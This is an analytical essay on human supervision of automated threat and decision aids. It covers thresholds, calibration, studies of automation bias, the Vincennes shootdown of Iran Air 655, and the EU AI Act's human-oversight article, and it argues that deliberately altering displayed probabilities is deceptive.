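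An officer who learns that both sensors respond to speed still doesn't know that their combined likelihood ratio is 8. But the officer only needs to know whether the ratio is high enough to cross the threshold. With prior odds of 1 to 9 and a ratio of 3 for the silent transponder, the radar and camera together need a ratio above 12 to justify firing. The radar's ratio alone is 6, and the combined ratio would be 24 if the two sensors were independent. The port's engineers may be able to tell from their logs whether the combined ratio is above 12, even if they can't determine it exactly.

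The shared cue can matter less when there is a third option, such as sending a patrol boat to look. If this has a cost of 0.3 on the same scale and always settles the question, it is the best choice at any probability between 0.3 and 0.925, which includes both rows of the table. The shared cue matters again once the detected boat is too close for anyone to go and look.

The rule also needs a cost ratio, which someone has to choose, and a calibrated probability. In fog, the port's alerts display 0.90 but are right only 70 per cent of the time, so officers who trusted the display would fire when they should wait.

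### When the label already contains a threshold

A system that displays only "threat" or "no threat" has already applied a threshold, which may suit a different decision from the one an officer must make. Suppose a designer wants to miss no threats and sets the port's system to raise an alert whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 0.2. That threshold is sensible for getting an officer's attention, but officers who took each alert as advice to fire would fire on boats whose probability of being a threat was only 0.25.

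The aid's threshold, or response bias, also changes what its answers mean, even when its accuracy stays the same. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested how people cope with this. Seventy adults from a Canadian university (average age 20) looked for mines in sonar images. In two blocks of 100 images, half of which contained a mine, a recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The system was right on 83 images in each block, but its errors differed between the blocks.

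| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked (of 50) | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms (of 50 images without a mine) | 6 | 12 |
| Chance of a mine if the system marks one | 87% | 79% |
| Chance of a mine if it marks nothing | 20% | 12% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. Under the high setting, a rectangle is weaker evidence of a mine, while a blank image is stronger evidence that there is none.

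Which setting is better depends on the costs and on how common mines are. In the experiment, the high setting found six more mines at the price of six more false alarms, so it was better if a miss was the worse mistake. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, 10,000 images would bring 12 more mines and 1,188 more false alarms. The high setting would then be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. (A navy might well think that it is.)

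Knocton and colleagues told half of the participants the false-alarm rate before each of these blocks. When the system became more willing to report a mine, so did the participants who weren't told the rate, and their response bias moved from 1.12 to 1.01. Among those who were told, it moved only from 1.12 to 1.09, which was not a significant change. Both shifts were small compared with the system's own, which works out to about 0.5 on the same scale. But mines were equally common in both blocks, so people had no reason to shift their own threshold with the system's.

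Knowing the rate did not make people better at finding mines. They were right about 81 or 82 per cent of the time with the system, compared with 84 per cent in their second block without it. If the person and the system made their mistakes independently, an ideal user could have reached about 90 per cent under either setting. Participants who knew the rate trusted the system more overall. Neither group trusted it significantly less under the high setting, although the paper concludes that false alarms reduced trust among those who didn't know the rate.

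There are two reasons for caution. The instructions gave the false-alarm rates as 12 and 24 per cent of trials, but these were percentages of the images without a mine, so anyone who took them literally expected twice as many false alarms as there were. The bias figures are also strange, because under the published formula values above 1 mean a strong lean towards "no mine", and a navy wants the opposite.

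Knocton and colleagues suggest telling users how likely a marked object is to be a mine. This probability would be more useful than the false-alarm rate because it is the figure users would compare with a decision threshold.

### Changing the number to change the decision

Officers who see an accurate probability may still give it the wrong weight. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A common formula for the weight is

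$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, a value fitted to survey answers from the United States, a probability of 0.90 gets a weight of 0.79 and a probability of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.17. A designer could compensate by inverting the formula, so that the display would show about 0.91 for a probability of 0.80 to give it a weight of 0.80.

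*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this on US online workers. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They rated each application before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment, and won or lost up to ten cents on each. Everyone in both experiments judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

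Each of four groups saw a neural network's probabilities either raw or calibrated, and with or without the prospect-theory correction. A fifth group saw numbers like the corrected, calibrated ones, but with outcomes chosen at random.

Calibration cut the network's expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But people's ratings followed the calibrated forecasts barely more closely than the raw ones for rain, and slightly less closely for loans. When the correction was added to the calibrated forecasts, they correlated with people's ratings significantly more strongly than any other version did for rain. For loans, the correlation was significantly stronger than for every version except the corrected raw forecasts. People trusted the version with random outcomes least and the others about equally.

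A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions. Someone who cancels whenever the chance of rain exceeds 50 per cent, and never otherwise, has a good rule, but their decisions correlate imperfectly with the forecast. The correction also spreads the forecasts out towards 0 and 1, which may raise the correlation by itself. In the loan experiment, the bonus measured decision quality, but Nizri and colleagues report only its overall average, 31 cents out of a possible two dollars.

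In a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions when an AI system overstated its confidence. But in the experiment with city photographs, an overconfident system helped people less than one whose confidence was accurate on average, so overstating confidence doesn't always help.

Altering the number can be defended as honest on the grounds that communication depends on what the listener understands. If officers who are told 0.80 act as though it were 0.68, a display that shows 0.91 conveys the intended 0.80.

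That argument fails for a supervisor who has a threshold. With the correction, the port's 0.727 would appear as about 0.85. An officer who had learned to fire only above 0.8, and who read the number correctly, would fire when the evidence called for waiting. (The approximation that Nizri and colleagues used would display 0.88. Its average error is less than one percentage point, but it is off by more than three near 0.9.)

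A port that kept a log would also discover that alerts displayed at 0.91 were right only 80 per cent of the time, the same pattern an overconfident classifier would produce. Officers who learned to discount the figure would then need a new correction.

A deeper objection to altering the number is that Kahneman and Tversky's weights describe how people act on probabilities, not what they believe. Someone can know that 0.90 means nine times in ten and still choose cautiously. That person has no misunderstanding to correct, so altering the number makes a choice for them without telling them.

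So a display that presents an altered figure as the probability is deceptive, even if its designer means well. The port could instead show the 0.727 unchanged and print the threshold beside it, along with the costs used to set it, so that an officer who disagreed with the costs could say so.

### Cadets, students and drones

Military staff might defer to a machine more than other people do, or less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets were tested in May 2025, and the public was surveyed in 2022. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

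Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half the recommendations were wrong.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 20 of 516 cases (3.9 per cent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals include rounds with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

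Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' education, including their training in AI. But in the same model, a person's background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft. The public managed 52 per cent, about as good as guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model adjusted for practice scores, but each person had only five practice aircraft, so the scores are a rough measure of skill. The samples also differed in nationality and sex, and much of the world started using chatbots between the two surveys.

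Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, but this can't be a true measure of disuse. They define following advice as switching to match it, so they seem to have counted people who were already right as rejecting the advice. If half of the advice was right, the cadets received correct AI advice about 258 times, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. Yet most cadets probably had the right answer already, so they had nothing to reject when the correct advice agreed with them.

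The cadets did pay attention to the adviser's credentials. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is reasonable outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the tested advisers were wrong as often as the others.

In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026), participants supervised an autonomous drone system under controlled disturbances and could trigger an emergency landing. Stronger disturbances significantly affected whether they intervened but made no notable difference to how fast they reacted. Perceived risk played a decisive part, which, according to the paper, suggests that people have an implicit threshold.

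A supervisor's threshold for landing may not suit the consequences of each mistake. An unnecessary landing might ruin a delivery, while a late one might injure someone on the ground. An experiment that varied the severity of these consequences could show whether people move their threshold when they should.

In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people, nearly nine in ten of them students, to classify simulated vessels without help from an AI system. Participants counted warning signs to label each vessel friendly, uncertain or suspect. They recognised at least 95 per cent of the friendly vessels but only 60 to 75 per cent of the suspect ones, and most of their mistakes put a vessel in a less threatening class.

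Schulze and colleagues interpret this as a cautious strategy that avoids overstating threats. It could also be oversight, because someone who misses a warning sign will count too few. Either way, the tendency is the opposite of the one Riveiro and colleagues found in experienced operators who saw the uncertainty in their data.

Such differences limit what students and hypothetical cases can show about working supervisors. An experiment with students can reasonably test whether a display is readable, or whether people drift towards an aid's bias when they aren't told about it, though Knocton and colleagues expect trained sonar operators to spot the system's errors faster. The threshold probably transfers least, because it depends on costs. The online loan officers lost at most ten cents for a mistake, and the picnic threatened by rain was hypothetical. West Point cadets are closer to the job,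 but they have not yet served as officers, and the aircraft they saw were pictures in a survey.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

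Accounts of what went wrong differ. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports a different account. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, wrote in his endorsement of the findings that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as capable of identifying an aircraft's type. The system collected accurate data, and people supplied the label. (This was the American military's investigation of its own ship, and it lacked evidence that only Iran could provide, such as the flight recorder.)

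The investigators compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

| | What the captain heard | What the tapes and other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Iranian F-14 fighter | An aircraft transmitting the code assigned to the airliner |
| Altitude | Descending | Climbing continuously, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Route | Veering towards the ship | Inside a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide |

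The F-14 label came from a single signal. Early in the flight, a crew member's console picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed the receiver at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it didn't automatically follow the airliner as the plane flew away. The signal may therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground. It never appeared again, but the label stayed. A fused classifier can also match a reading to the wrong object, and an attribution would correctly trace the label to the transponder signal without revealing the error.

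The false reports of a descent began 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. The crew member who made them had a screen in front of him showing that the aircraft was climbing. Three others on watch agreed with him, but the inquiry could not establish that they had done so independently. If they were relying on his report, their agreement added little evidence, just as a second sensor adds little when it responds to the same cue as the first.

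Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested that stress and certainty that the aircraft was a fighter had led the man to misperceive data that didn't fit. The error was hard to catch because the large screens that the captain and his advisers used could not show altitude in real time. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have read the altitude from his own console, but he passed on the report without checking because he "had no reason to doubt" the people who made it.

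The two senior officers who endorsed the inquiry disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, wrote that the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft at that range could still attack. He also argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

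Crowe's position is, in effect, that failing to stop a real attack would have been so harmful that the threshold for firing was low, and the probability of an attack would have exceeded it even with correct data. If he was right, a better explanation of the sensor data would not have saved the airliner. But the captain had permission to fire at 20 miles and waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind expected from a fighter. That suggests evidence could still change his mind.

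The starting label was also part of the problem. Local guidance required crews to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered that guidance corrected. The rule gave every airliner from an airfield with scheduled passenger flights a hostile label before any sensor reading.

Crowe's first public statements contained some of the same errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he described the airliner as diving and outside its normal corridor. After the inquiry, he recommended that the Navy look at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

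### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a provider must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
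- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of the explanation tools available;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

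These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain systems in policing and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Many of the systems in the experiments would be exempt. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to the submarine or the mine hunters. For cars, aircraft and ships' equipment, it mostly leaves such requirements to each sector's own rules.

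Article 14 mentions relying too much on a system but not relying on it too little, although an overseer who rejects a correct warning can do just as much harm. It also doesn't require the provider to tell the overseer which threshold produced a label, or how the designer weighed false alarms against missed detections. An overseer could have every power Article 14 lists and still not know whether "threat" meant a probability above 0.2 or above 0.8.
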